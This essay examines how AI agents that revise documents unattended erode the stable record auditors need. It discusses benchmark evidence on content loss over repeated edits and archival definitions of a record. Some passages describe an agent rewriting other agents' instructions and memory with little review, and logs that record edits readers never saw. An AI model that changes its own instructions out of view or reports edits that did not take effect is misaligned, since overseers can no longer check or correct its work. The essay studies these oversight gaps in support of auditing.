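# Self-updating documents and the loss of a stable record for oversight

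## What is a self-updating document, and what does an auditor need from it?

A self-updating document is a document, policy or codebase that an AI system revises repeatedly without a person starting each revision. Software companies now maintain product documentation this way, and teams do the same with internal wikis, briefs and reports. This keeps the text current, but makes it harder to establish later what the text was on the day someone based a decision on it.

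A hypothetical company keeps a supplier-risk brief, a few pages that rate each supplier and flag those that deliver late. An AI system revises the brief every night. On 14 March a manager reads revision 212 and relies on it in signing a contract. On 11 April revision 240 raises the threshold for flagging a supplier from "over 30 days late" to "over 60". On 15 June an auditor reviewing the contract opens the brief and sees revision 305.

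Suppose the supplier was running 45 days late in March. The manager read revision 212, which showed a warning for that delay, and signed anyway. The auditor is reading revision 305, which shows no warning for a 45-day delay, so the signature looks routine. Nothing in revision 305 shows that the 60-day threshold is new. The auditor can't apply the old threshold to the current table either, because the delivery figures have also changed. Even the link in the manager's email of 14 March probably opens the June text. The company may have had an excellent reason for changing the threshold, but the auditor still needs to know what the manager read.

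### Terms

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as editing files, over many steps with little human direction. A revision is a saved change to a document and also the version it produces, so "revision 212" refers to both an edit and the text the manager read. A snapshot is a complete, fixed copy of a document as it stood at one moment. If the manager had saved a PDF of the brief to the contract file, that PDF would be a snapshot. A diff is a list of the differences between two versions.

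Provenance is information about where content came from, who or what changed it, and which sources the changes drew on. An audit log is a time-ordered list of actions kept so that others can check them later. Neither can replace a snapshot. For example, a log may show that the agent edited the brief at 2 a.m. on 11 April but not which words it changed. "Record" here means a document kept as evidence of an activity, though archivists and statutes define it more narrowly.

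### What sets the agent going

How much an auditor can recover depends partly on what triggers the edits. When a manager asks an agent to tighten a paragraph, there is a person who requested the edit and probably looked at the result. A document is self-updating only if an agent edits it unattended. *What are Custom Agents?*, by the workplace software company Notion, says that the company's ordinary assistant works on demand, while its Custom Agents run in the background on a schedule (every day at midnight, for instance) or after an event such as a new comment.

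Notion logs what triggered each run and what the agent did, and it keeps old versions of the agent's settings. But its recommended model setting, Auto, lets Notion choose the model for each request, so different models can write consecutive nightly revisions of a page under the same agent's name.

Self-updating documents can change in response to events as well as on a schedule. Google's Code Wiki regenerates a codebase's documentation after every change to the code (Hurley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing Code Wiki*). The documentation company Mintlify instead has an agent that drafts a change when code changes or when customers keep asking the same support question, then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change for a person to review (Isquick, 2026, *Autopilot*).

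*The Harness and Memory Architecture Behind Self-Updating Docs* (Foster, 2026) describes a second agent in Mintlify's system that runs every day, reads the logs of past runs and can rewrite the editing agents' triggers, skills and shared memory. It aims to get as many proposals merged as possible while reviewers accept more than 80% of them. Mintlify's own acceptance rate rose from 70% to 90% after the redesign, but that rate doesn't measure how closely reviewers read the proposals. So people may approve the text while an agent revises the instructions that produced it, and an auditor asking why a passage appeared would need the instructions as they stood when it was written.

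A page that loads its data each time someone opens it is even harder to audit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can publish web pages called artifacts. According to Anthropic's documentation, these can fetch data through the viewer's own accounts at every viewing, so two people opening the same dashboard can see different data. Anthropic says that each publication becomes a version whose content an organisation can retrieve. But the live figures load only when someone opens the page, so a retrieved version may well lack the numbers that a manager saw. If the supplier-risk brief worked like this, there might be no revision 212 to find. Anthropic's *Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude* (2026) describes a partial remedy in a related product, where each chart shows the query behind it and the time of the last data refresh. That helps if the database can still return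 its March contents.

### A public design: the LLM Wiki

In April 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) proposed an influential design in which a large language model (LLM) writes and maintains a personal or company wiki. The LLM works each new source into a set of linked pages and keeps them current. The usual approach is to search a collection of documents afresh for every question, so nothing accumulates. His short note, *LLM Wiki*, is meant to be pasted into a coding agent, which then builds the details with its user.

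| Part | Contents | Who changes it | Does it stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sources | Articles, papers, data files | A person adds items; the agent only reads them | Each item does; the collection grows |
| Wiki pages | Summaries, topic pages, comparisons | The agent | No |
| Instruction file (the "schema") | Structure, conventions, workflows | The person and the agent together | No |
| Log | Dated entries for what the agent did | The agent adds entries | Old entries should |

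When a new source comes in, the agent reads it, writes a summary, updates the related pages and the index, and adds a line to the log. A single source might touch 10 to 15 pages. When someone asks a question, the agent answers from the wiki, and a good answer can be added as a new page. Some pages may therefore be based on the agent's own earlier writing rather than directly on a source. The agent also periodically checks the wiki for contradictions, stale claims and missing links.

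If the invented company used this pattern for its brief, the delivery records would be raw sources and the brief would be a wiki page. The new threshold might come from a new source, such as a memo from the purchasing department. It might also come from an edit to the instruction file, and then the auditor could read every source without finding the reason for the change.

The parts that stay fixed do so because the agent follows instructions. Karpathy's note tells the agent never to modify the sources and calls the log append-only, meaning that new entries can be added but old ones can't be changed or deleted. It specifies no lock on either. Saboia Moreira and Sweet (2026) built a reusable version at the University of Notre Dame, and *Beyond Memory* describes its log as append-only "by convention". Karpathy does point out that the wiki has a version history because it is a Git repository,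 a folder whose successive states are stored by a version-control program. The suggested log entry contains only a date, an operation and a title, so any record of the actual wording has to come from Git. Everything in the note is optional, so a team could follow it faithfully and keep no log at all.

In practice, the design can be looser still. *Karpathy's LLM Wiki as Agent Memory* (Jones, 2026) describes an agent that tracks speakers and trends for several conferences. It merges, corrects and occasionally retires knowledge without human involvement. For online discussions, it writes a summary page instead of preserving every post, and returns to the raw links only when needed. A link to a live discussion is a weak fixed source because other people can edit or delete the posts.

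The pattern has spread anyway. Nous Research includes it in its Hermes agent, with a log "rotated yearly". *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a test of business agents, gives its agents much the same layout, with a change log that names the source of each change. A follow-up design, LLM Wiki v2, recommends audit trails, but *Memory as Metabolism* (2026) observes that the recommendation is informal and doesn't state what a wiki must do.

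Builders also disagree about what to do with a claim that turns out to be wrong. According to Saboia Moreira and Sweet, LLM Wiki v2 overwrites the claim. Their own template leaves it in place and adds a pointer to the correction. Overwriting gives current readers a cleaner page, but an auditor would much rather have the old claim kept alongside the pointer.

### Five questions for the auditor

The auditor of the invented brief has to be able to answer these:

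1. What text did the document contain at a given time? Here that means the wording and figures of revision 212, plus some evidence that 212 was the live revision when the manager opened the brief.
2. What changed, and which person or model changed it? A diff would show the new threshold in revision 240. "The agent did it" is a thin answer to the rest if the service picks a different model each night, or if a colleague also edits the page by hand.
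3. On what sources, and for what reason? A new company policy, an edit to the agent's instructions and a misread email could all produce the same sentence.
4. Who approved it or relied on it? The manager relied on revision 212. If a named person last reviewed and accepted the brief in February, that snapshot is the approved baseline, and nobody has vouched for anything added since.
5. Could the record be altered or incomplete? If so, the answers to the other four are only as good as the gaps allow.

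Engineers who investigate agent failures have arrived at a similar list. The list in *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, covers what the agent did, whether the record can be trusted, whether anyone can inspect or reproduce it later, and what changed and with what effect. Two of the paper's points apply directly here. Without cryptographic protection, a tampered log looks exactly like a genuine one. And because AI providers keep changing their models, running an agent again is "a new experiment, not a reproduction", so the company can't recover revision 212 by giving the March instructions to the June agent. The engineers' list omits the human side of question four, which is who approved the text or acted on it.

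Auditors increasingly use agents themselves, so the same questions apply to their own work. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) recommends that the record of an agent-assisted audit show which parts an agent generated, what the auditor accepted or changed, and which agent versions produced the result.

A small case from Saboia Moreira and Sweet shows what good records make possible. Two researchers were building a web scraper, a program that extracts answers from websites, and two of their experiments were each recorded as answering 20 out of 20 questions. Then one of them noticed an answer that cited the model's "prior knowledge" instead of the page. The scoring had also counted replies such as "not visible on this page" as answers. The wiki still held the question-by-question results, so the researcher could rescore both experiments without rerunning them, and the totals fell to 14 and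 12. After a fix and a fresh run, both came to 18. The original claims of 20 remain on the wiki beside the corrections. This is one two-person project, but the audit depended on old detail that a system that kept less might well have thrown away.

### What agents change

Long before agents, people edited documents that were already in use, such as staff handbooks, wikis and online terms of service, and auditors have always had to ask which version applied. Agents make this harder in a few ways.

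One problem is the number of revisions. Karpathy argues that people abandon wikis because the upkeep grows faster than the value, and that an agent reduces the effort of upkeep to almost nothing. That is a real benefit, but the tedium also limited how often people revised documents. A person might have revised the supplier-risk brief once a quarter and told colleagues about it. The agent revises it every night, and few managers will read 93 diffs to find the one that matters.

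Agents also tend to rewrite whole passages. A person raising a threshold usually changes one number, but an agent may reword the whole section along with it, so the diff marks nearly every line as changed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises small diffs because large generated rewrites make stale claims and contradictions harder to detect. It describes an agent-facing file that contained 35 rules while its header still listed 29. A reader can catch that error by counting the rules, but a fluent paragraph with a changed threshold contains no similar clue.

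Users of the LLM Wiki have raised related worries in the comments under Karpathy's note. One asks how to preserve the original nuance as the model keeps rewriting pages. Another, who had run a similar system for about six months with more than 4,000 linked entries, says the biggest failure is drift, where the agent misses some of the cross-references it should update and pages become outdated without anyone noticing. These are anecdotes, and experiments give a better measure of how much damage repeated editing does.

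An auditor can interview a human editor about a change made in April, but an agent generally can't remember making one, because "each new session begins with no memory of what came before", as Anthropic's engineers put it in a post quoted by VentureBeat. If the auditor asks in June why the agent raised the threshold, it can read whatever files survive and give a plausible reason, but that reason is inferred rather than remembered. Some products give agents a memory, but that memory is also text that software revises. In Mintlify's system, as Foster describes it, the daily agent can rewrite it.

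Human memory is fallible too. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people, after one week, misremembered whether they had created ideas and text with AI. Correct attribution fell most when people and AI had worked on the text together. Agents have an advantage over human editors here because software can log every step of a run as it happens, including the trigger and any errors. Few human editors keep such a record. For the invented brief, a run log from the night of revision 240 would probably help the auditor more than any interview.

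## How much do AI agents damage a document by editing it repeatedly?

An agent that revises a document every night has many chances to damage parts it wasn't asked to change. The most direct measurement of this damage is in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), which tested 19 LLMs on long series of edits to real documents from 52 professional fields. After 20 edits, the three best models had lost or garbled about a quarter of the content on average. Those were the best models of spring 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them. The test was also harsher than a typical nightly update, so its results don't directly show how much damage a working agent would do.

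### How the test works

To measure damage, researchers usually compare the edited document with a correct version, but writing correct versions for thousands of edits takes a lot of work. The DELEGATE-52 benchmark avoids this by using edits that have an exact inverse. A model is told to transform a document. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it is given the transformed document and told to reverse the change. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference in content is damage.

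If s is the original, the first edit produces t = LLM(s; forward instruction) and the second produces s′ = LLM(t; inverse instruction), completing one round trip. A similarity function, sim(s, s′), scores from 0 to 1 how closely s′ matches s, and the paper reports this score as a percentage. The main experiment chains ten round trips, or 20 edits, each starting from the previous one's output. The score after k edits compares the current text with s, so damage from the second round trip still lowers the score after the tenth unless a later edit repairs it.

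One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The forward instruction is to split the ledger into files, one for each expense category, and the inverse is to merge those files into a single ledger in date order. The model therefore has to categorise every transaction, copy it unchanged, and later put all the transactions back in sequence. It also receives five other documents from the organisation, including a reimbursement policy, and should ignore all five.

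Suppose the model skips a transaction while splitting the ledger. The merging session never receives that transaction, so the merged ledger is one entry short. If the model instead copies $480 as $840, the merged ledger has the right number of entries but the wrong total. The next round trip might convert the amounts to euros and back, and the error would remain.

Each field has its own scoring program, because ordinary text comparison doesn't distinguish harmless changes from serious ones. The recipe scorer, for example, extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, and weights them 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg or reordering the ingredient list doesn't affect it.

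The method can't show which half of the round trip caused a low score. A model could also score well by doing very little, since an edit that was never made is easy to reverse. To check for this, the researchers had GPT 5.4 classify about 12,400 individual edits. It judged that the models had attempted all or part of the instruction in 94% of them. In about one in six, though, the model attempted only part of the instruction, so the scores are probably slightly too high.

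### Rare, large failures

All 19 models lost content, and the average loss was about half. The table shows the three best models and three others. The last column counts runs with at least one large failure, meaning a single round trip that lost 10 points or more.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large failure by edit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
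| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models left it nearly undamaged after 20 edits. The researchers called a model "ready" for a field if it still scored at least 98 at the end. Most models met that standard only in Python, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met it in 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better on repetitive, structured files than on prose. A supplier-risk brief contains both, so its table might be damaged less than the paragraphs explaining it.

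In individual runs, a model typically completed some round trips almost perfectly and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. These large failures accounted for about 80% of the total loss, although the averages suggest slow erosion. Stronger models had fewer large failures and had them later, but they weren't noticeably better at avoiding small errors.

Anyone who checks a document by sampling its history can easily miss damage concentrated in one revision. In the invented example, the brief went through 93 revisions between the version the manager read and the one the auditor opened. If a single revision did most of the damage, an auditor who opens ten diffs at random has about an 11% chance of seeing it.

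It also helps explain why a short test predicts the results of a long run poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits, but Kimi finished 16 points ahead. By the second edit, only 15% of GPT 5's runs and 19% of Kimi's had suffered a large failure, so a test that stopped there would have missed most of the failures that later separated them. Extrapolating from the first round trip doesn't help either. If every round trip had done proportionally as much damage as the first, GPT 5 would have finished at about 41 and Kimi at about 39, which reverses their order and puts Kimi 25 points too low.

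### Missing content and altered content

Damage is either deletion, where content from the original is missing, or corruption, where the content is there but wrong. Laban and colleagues separated the two by counting elements, such as ledger entries or ingredients, in the 38 fields where such a count makes sense. Coverage is the number of elements in the returned document divided by the number in the original, capped at 1. The loss from deletion is 1 − coverage, and the loss from corruption is coverage − score. If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 95 entries and a score of 0.80, deletion accounts for 5 points of the loss and corruption for the other 15. The count is crude, because if a model drops one entry and makes up another, the loss is counted entirely as corruption.

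Deletion made up 70–73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, the two weakest models, but only 22–27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. The contrast was much smaller in a separate analysis that labelled individual failures by type, where deletion accounted for 28–43% of failures depending on the model. On both measures, the strongest models mostly altered content rather than deleting it.

So better models do less damage, but readers will probably find the damage harder to spot. A deletion often leaves a trace, because the document gets shorter or a total no longer matches its rows. If the agent dropped a supplier from the invented brief, a manager who knows the company's suppliers might well notice. If it changed that supplier's delay from 45 days to 25, the row would still have a believable number, and the warning would disappear for what looks like a good reason. To catch the change, the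 manager would need the delivery records or the text from before the edit.

This is an argument rather than a finding about human readers, but one of the paper's side experiments supports it. The researchers had GPT 5.4 compare original and returned documents and rate how well the meaning was preserved. On pairs of similar length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the benchmark's scores. LLM judges tended to overrate documents that looked right but contained serious errors, even though they had both versions to compare, whereas a manager who opens the brief has only one.

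### What makes the damage worse

Editing damaged longer documents more, and the gap widened with each round. In tests of GPT 5.4 on five kinds of document, those of 10,000 tokens (roughly 7,500 English words) scored about 7 points below those of 1,000 tokens after two edits. After 20 edits, the longer documents scored 59.9 and the shorter ones 91.4.

More edits also did more damage. In runs extended to 100 edits, GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9 after the first 20 to 58.7 after all 100. The losses slowed, but the scores of the four models tested never levelled off. Removing irrelevant files reduced the damage, raising GPT 5.4's score after 20 edits from 71.5 to 77.8. A company agent with access to a large shared folder will come across many such files.

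Four GPT models all did worse when given basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, by about 6 points on average and by 3 for GPT 5.4. With the tools, the models had to process two to five times as much input. Running code should help, because an agent can use it to search and replace a phrase without retyping the rest of the document, but most of the models still mainly wrote out files by hand. GPT 5.4 used code far more than GPT 4.1 did (45% against 10%), so later models may benefit more from the same tools.

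The result most relevant to a nightly brief is probably in an appendix, where GPT 5.4 repeated a single kind of edit and its inverse ten times and finished at about 87. It finished at about 67 in the main experiment, which cycled through several kinds of edit. Refreshing only the delivery figures every night is closer to the repetitive test, while regrouping the suppliers by region and merging two tables is closer to the main experiment. Complicated edits were also riskier. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, the average score fell from 94.0 for edits that needed one kind of operation, such as sorting, to 82.6 for edits that needed five.

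### Does the result apply to working agents?

The researchers qualify their findings in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps. They also used a simple harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps. They say production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops, better orchestration and specialised tools.

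The objection that the test is a stress test is fair. Few companies repeatedly split a ledger into separate files and reassemble it, so GPT 5.4's 71.5 is not a forecast for a brief whose agent updates a few rows a night. The lack of human checking is a much weaker objection here, because by definition an agent edits a self-updating document unattended.

The harness can make a large difference. In *DOCOPS*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 210 one-off tasks on Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 14% of them with a fixed set of document tools, 52% with a command line, and 67% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with written guidance for each file type. DELEGATE-52's results, which came from basic tools, may well understate what a good product can do. But even the best set-up in *DOCOPS*, the one that passed 67%, failed about one task in three.

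Microsoft gives no measurements of how much verification loops help, and other evidence is mixed. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested what happens when an agent hands certain decisions to a separate system called Jev. On spreadsheet tasks, having Jev verify the work raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 60% to 66%, but lowered the much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol's from 88% to 81%. It also lowered the success rates of the other four models. In one case, Jev rejected a cell that contained an unevaluated formula, and GPT-5.4 mini then wrote in the correct value. In another, Jev rejected GPT-6.1 Sol's output because some cells were intentionally blank, and a mistaken rejection like this can push a good agent into making an unnecessary edit.

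The biggest limitation of these results is probably their age. No one seems to have published a rerun of DELEGATE-52 on newer models, which would very likely do better. Within the GPT family, the final score rose from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4 in only 16 months.

*WordEval* (November 2026) tested newer models on edits to Word files, checking whether they made the requested change and preserved the other content. Anthropic's Opus 5 failed 83 cases. It submitted no document in 24 of them and a valid file with an error in the other 59. The most common error was a wrong setting on a requested element, such as the wrong numbering format for footnotes. Only about five of the 59 errors were changes in the wrong place or changes that nobody had requested. That is encouraging, because reviewers have the least reason to look for stray changes. But WordEval grades each case separately, so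 it doesn't measure how errors build up over 20 edits.

### Damage outside the edited passage

DELEGATE-52's main test uses plain text. Office files also contain formulas, heading levels and links between cells, and an edit can break these without changing how the page looks. Jiang and colleagues used a program to check each finished file for such damage. Averaged over its set-ups, GPT-5.5 passed 72.5% of the simplest tasks, which required one edit, but only 23.7% of tasks that drew on several documents. Excel was the most fragile format. Across all models and set-ups, agents passed only about 6% of long tasks confined to a single workbook.

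Some agents made each local edit but lost track of the document as a whole. In one PDF task, the agent edited individual pages and delivered a file that still contained outdated or misplaced material. Even more often, agents accepted a result that looked right without checking the underlying content, as when a spreadsheet cell contained a plausible fixed number where the task required a formula. In a self-updating document, that number may be correct on the night the agent writes it but will be wrong as soon as new delivery figures arrive.

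One precaution is to make the agent change as little text as possible. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a system for AI-drafted manuscripts that replaces a single line instead of regenerating the whole section. In a test where a script supplied the correct edits, the line-by-line method scored 1.00 for preserving existing work and section rewrites scored 0.00. That is close to what one would expect when the edits are known to be correct. A real model also has to pick the right line and write the right replacement, and the paper leaves a broader test of that for later work.

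An agent that makes small edits can also damage a document by changing too little. Suppose revision 240 of the invented brief raised the threshold in the main rule, but a footnote two pages later still gave the old threshold of 30 days. The brief would contradict itself even though the edit preserved every line outside the rule.

*LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a map of the document that links each passage to the passages it cites, those it needs to make sense, the section that contains it, and others on a similar topic. Before an edit, the system gives the model the target passage and the most important linked ones, up to a fixed number of tokens. Afterwards, it checks whether cross-references still point to something that exists and whether a changed term affects other passages. In the invented brief, a link between the rule and the footnote would bring up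 the footnote for review.

The comparison method gave the model the entire document but let it change only the target section. LEDGER raised the average consistency score from 56.6% to 76.5% across six models, all older than the leaders in DELEGATE-52. So seeing the whole document wasn't enough for those models to keep it consistent, and the map solved only part of the problem. The paper's overall pass rate is harder to interpret, because it is higher than the average for any of the criteria it supposedly combines.

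Timing can cause damage even when the model edits perfectly. *RevGuard* (2026) gives an example in which an agent opens a shared paper to change its title. Before the agent finishes, a human author rewrites part of the text. The agent then saves its older copy of the whole file with the new title, which erases the author's changes. The title is right and the file compiles, so there is no sign of an error. The same could happen to the invented brief if a colleague corrected a delivery date during the nightly run. The correction would survive only if the system had saved that version before the agent overwrote it.

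Software can change a document just by opening and re-saving it. *EditPPT* (2026) describes a test in which researchers opened and re-saved 28 slide decks without editing them. LibreOffice changed 4.5% of the shapes in the median deck. Google Slides could import only 19 of the decks, and changed 19.4% of the shapes in the median one. An auditor comparing two versions of such a deck would have to separate the agent's edits from the software's changes.

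Edits can also be lost. A Word document is a compressed folder of files written in XML, a markup language. *WordInferBench* (2026) describes agents that unpack the folder, edit the XML and recompress it. Even when the edit looks correct, Word may reject the resulting file or silently discard the change. The agent's log could then list an edit that no reader saw.

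## What counts as a record when the content keeps changing?

After a few months of nightly edits, a company has hundreds of versions of a document and may not know which to keep as evidence. Archivists have worked on this question since at least the 1990s, starting from a definition that predates computers. They define a record as a document that a person or organisation makes or receives in the course of a practical activity and sets aside for action or reference. InterPARES's *Glossary* defines setting a document aside as declaring it a record and retaining it for future use. Statutes and courts have their own definitions of a record.

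A document is a record because of how it relates to the work of the people who keep it, not because of its wording, according to Duranti and Thibodeau (2006) in *The Concept of Record in Interactive, Experiential and Dynamic Environments*. If the manager in the invented example filed a copy of revision 212 with the contract, that copy is a record of the purchase, but an identical copy that a colleague downloaded and forgot about is not.

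Both worked on InterPARES, an international research project on preserving electronic records, directed by the archival scholar Luciana Duranti. Its first phase, from 1999 to 2001, identified six characteristics that an electronic record must have:

- a fixed form
- unchangeable content
- explicit links to other records
- an identifiable administrative context
- an author, an addressee and a writer
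- an action that the record is part of or supports

Revision 212 supported an action, the signing of the contract, but it isn't linked to the contract unless someone linked them. Identifying the writer is harder. InterPARES defines the author as the person or organisation with the authority to issue the record, and the writer as the person who determines its wording. Duranti and Thibodeau insist that both are people, even when a cash machine produces the record, because bank staff set the policies that the machine follows. This reasoning works better for a receipt with a fixed layout than for the brief, because the person who wrote the agent's instructions didn't choose the brief's sentences and may never have read them. Naming that person as the writer settles who is responsible for the text, but it doesn't explain why a particular sentence is there.

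### Fixed form and stable content in a digital file

Stable content is the simpler requirement. It means that nobody can overwrite, alter, delete or add to the data and the message, as Duranti (2007) puts it in *The InterPARES 2 Project (2002–2007)*. The live brief does not meet this requirement because its content changes every night.

A digital file is a string of bits that software has to turn into a page, so MacNeil, in *Providing Grounds for Trust*, sets two requirements for fixed form. The stored bits must stay complete and unaltered, and the organisation must maintain the technology and procedures to display the record as it appeared when the organisation set it aside. InterPARES later relaxed the first requirement. For example, a company can merge five word-processor files into one PDF, as long as readers still see the same document.

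Form includes whatever the author deliberately used to convey meaning. If the invented brief marked late suppliers only by printing their names in red, a plain-text export would keep all the words but no longer show which suppliers were late.

The project looked for records in 22 working systems and found them in only 12. The material in the other ten mostly lacked a fixed form or stable content. Duranti (2007) summarised this as "most systems that should contain records do not", but the share without records was just under half. These were case studies rather than a representative survey, and they are now about 25 years old. The records in the 12 systems were poor, and in most of those systems nothing showed which records concerned the same matter. Many company wikis probably have that fault today.

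### Bounded variability

The project's second phase, which began in 2002, studied systems designed to change, such as interactive artworks, scientific atlases and online government services. VanMap, a digital map that City of Vancouver departments used in their daily work, was the closest to the supplier-risk brief. Each update overwrote the old data, so staff could reproduce the map behind a decision only until the next update. Duranti and Thibodeau concluded that VanMap kept no records, although the city could modify it to do so.

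A strict rule against change would also exclude an online sales catalogue, because each visitor sees a different selection of goods. InterPARES accommodated such cases with the concept of bounded variability, which allows a record's form or content to vary if fixed rules limit the variation, so that the same query always gives the same result. The whole catalogue is then the record, and each page is a view of part of it.

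Duranti and Thibodeau found a precedent in medieval Europe. Notaries often recorded only a deed's particulars, such as the parties, date and property, on the corner of a parchment, and kept the standard wording in a separate book of formulas. If a descendant asked for the full deed a century later, a notary could write it out by combining the two. This worked because the notes didn't change and the book's instructions matched the period of the transaction. A notary who applied the latest formulas to an old sale would have produced a different deed.

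Suppose the invented company replaced its brief with a dashboard that lists every supplier more than 30 days late. The queries are fixed, but their results also depend on what happens to the data. The table applies Duranti and Thibodeau's classification of digital documents to several versions of the dashboard.

| Set-up | Would the March query give the March result in June? | Could it be a record of what the manager saw? |
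|---|---|---|
| Fixed queries on data that stays fixed | Yes | Yes, if the other requirements are met |
| Fixed queries on data that each update overwrites | No | No, unless the company keeps the old data |
| Fixed queries on outside data that the system doesn't store | No | No, though the stored query may be a record of the rule |
| Software that rewrites its own rules | No | No |
| A saved copy of the display from any of these | It no longer needs to | Yes, if someone sets it aside with its context |

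An ordinary dashboard on live data therefore fails, even if nobody ever edits a query.

Even keeping the old data may not be enough, as the project found with an online atlas of Antarctica. Any two users who made the same selections would see the same document, so in principle the atlas could reproduce every view. But it stored no date, addressee or purpose for any of them, and Duranti and Thibodeau decided that the views weren't records. A dashboard would likewise need to log which manager opened it, on what day and for which contract. The atlas's creators did consider its contents records, and according to Duranti (2007) the project never settled the matter. The dispute shows a tension in the archival definition, which generally accepts whatever the creator treats as a record but also requires it to stay fixed.

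A brief that a language model rewrites is even further from being a record. Bounded variability requires fixed rules, and the same prompt can produce different wording each time. The company also changes its own rules, as when revision 240 changed the threshold. Duranti and Thibodeau found it difficult to see how a document with changing rules could be a record at all, except perhaps as a draft. In theory, the company could freeze the model, the prompt and the source data, and remove the randomness from the model's choice of words, but saving the text would take far less work.

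InterPARES classifies the captured output of a self-modifying system as a static document, so each saved revision of the brief could become a record even though the live page can't. The agent's instructions may deserve the same treatment. InterPARES uses the term "prospective record" for a document that guides later action, such as a regulation or a musical score. The instruction file in force on 11 April fits that description, and a company that saved only the brief would lose it.

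Another question is which variations count as harmless. InterPARES came to define fixed form as the aspects of form that the author intended or could control, which makes the author's intention part of the test. But in a case Roeder describes in *Art and Digital Records*, even the author was a poor guide to the original. Researchers moved a piece for bassoon and electronics to newer technology and played it to its composer, who said, "I like it, but it's not mine." He then updated the piece himself, added sounds that the old equipment couldn't make, kept the title and gave performers only the new version.

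Nobody can consult an agent's intentions in that way, so the company would do better to decide in advance what may vary. It could let the agent fill in delivery figures on a fixed template and require a person to change the threshold. If it also kept the old figures and templates, its system would be close to the notaries', and it would have a much stronger claim to bounded variability. The drawback is that the agent could no longer improve the prose.

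### A perfect copy of a false brief

A record can be authentic and still be wrong, so archivists distinguish between reliability, authenticity and integrity. Duranti's *Continuity and Transformation in the Role of the Archivist* defines them roughly as follows. Reliability is the trustworthiness of a record as a statement of fact. It depends on how complete the record is, whether its author had the authority to issue it, and how closely its creation was controlled. Authenticity means that the record is what it purports to be and has not been tampered with or corrupted. It has two parts, identity and integrity. Identity consists of the details that distinguish the record from every other, and integrity means that the record is whole and its message unaltered.

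Suppose the agent had misread the delivery data, and revision 212 said the supplier was 25 days late when the true figure was 45. The manager saved a PDF of the brief, signed the contract and filed the two together. The PDF would be authentic and have full integrity, but it would be unreliable on the point that mattered. Better storage wouldn't have helped, because the error was there before anyone saved the file. Nor would it prevent the damage that Laban and colleagues measured in repeated editing, since a version history can perfectly preserve a ledger that is already garbled.

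Although the PDF is wrong, it is still the best evidence of what the manager read. If a colleague changed 25 to 45 in the file in May, the file would be more accurate but no longer authentic, because it would seem to record a warning that the manager never saw. The correction belongs in a separate note or a new version.

Integrity is also of limited use without identity. An auditor can learn little from an unaltered file called "brief_final.pdf" if nothing connects it to revision 212 or to the contract. InterPARES's *Definition of Electronic Records in the Public Sector* sets out eight requirements that support a presumption of authenticity. The first is that details such as names, dates and the matter concerned stay inseparably attached to the record. Keeping them in an audit trail elsewhere in the system isn't enough, because the record may be moved without it. The organisation must also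 control who can create, change or destroy records, and must identify the official copy when there are several. An agent with permission to edit the folder of saved briefs would weaken the presumption even if it never changed a file. The requirements are cumulative, so a company that meets five of them still has a case for authenticity, though a weaker one than a company that meets all eight.

### The records continuum

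Another school of archivists thinks that this search for a finished object misses much of what a record is. In the older "life cycle" view, records pass through stages, from daily use to storage and then to an archive or destruction. In 1996 the Australian archival scholar Frank Upward instead proposed the records continuum, which he describes as "a time/space model, not a life of the records model" (*Structuring the Records Continuum Part One*). Its proponents call its four overlapping dimensions create, capture, organise and pluralise.

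In the invented example, the agent creates the text of revision 212. The company captures it as evidence by linking it to the contract and organises it with its other purchasing records. The text enters the fourth dimension when people outside the company, such as a regulator or a historian, use it for their own purposes. Each new use adds context, so in that sense the record is never finished, and the dimensions aren't stages that it completes and leaves behind.

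Some writers in this tradition call records fluid, but on the usual reading the captured content stays fixed while its context grows. That doesn't allow a company to overwrite the text. In *Yesterday, Today and Tomorrow*, McKemmish (1999) says that recordkeeping professionals should set up regimes that manage records from their creation, so that the records can serve several purposes, now and later. For a self-updating document, that means deciding what to capture before the agent makes its first edit, because a later decision may come too late to save text that has been overwritten.

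InterPARES and the continuum view agree that control has to start at creation. They differ more on what should happen afterwards. InterPARES requires the brief to stop changing at some point, so that there is a stable text with a date, responsible people and a link to the action it supported. Under the continuum view, the company should also keep adding links to revision 240 when it replaces the threshold, to the audit in June, and to any later dispute. Without those links, someone who finds revision 212 in a folder might assume that its 30-day rule still applies.

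The obvious objection is that this takes a lot of work. Van Bussel (2017), in *The theoretical framework for the 'archive-as-is'*, writes that the theory is very hard to apply when managing business records day to day. He also criticises it for ignoring how archivists' own preconceptions shape what they keep. An agent could do much of the tedious linking, but its choices about which events matter would also shape the context. Those links would need dates and a responsible person, as the brief does.

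### Three candidates for the record

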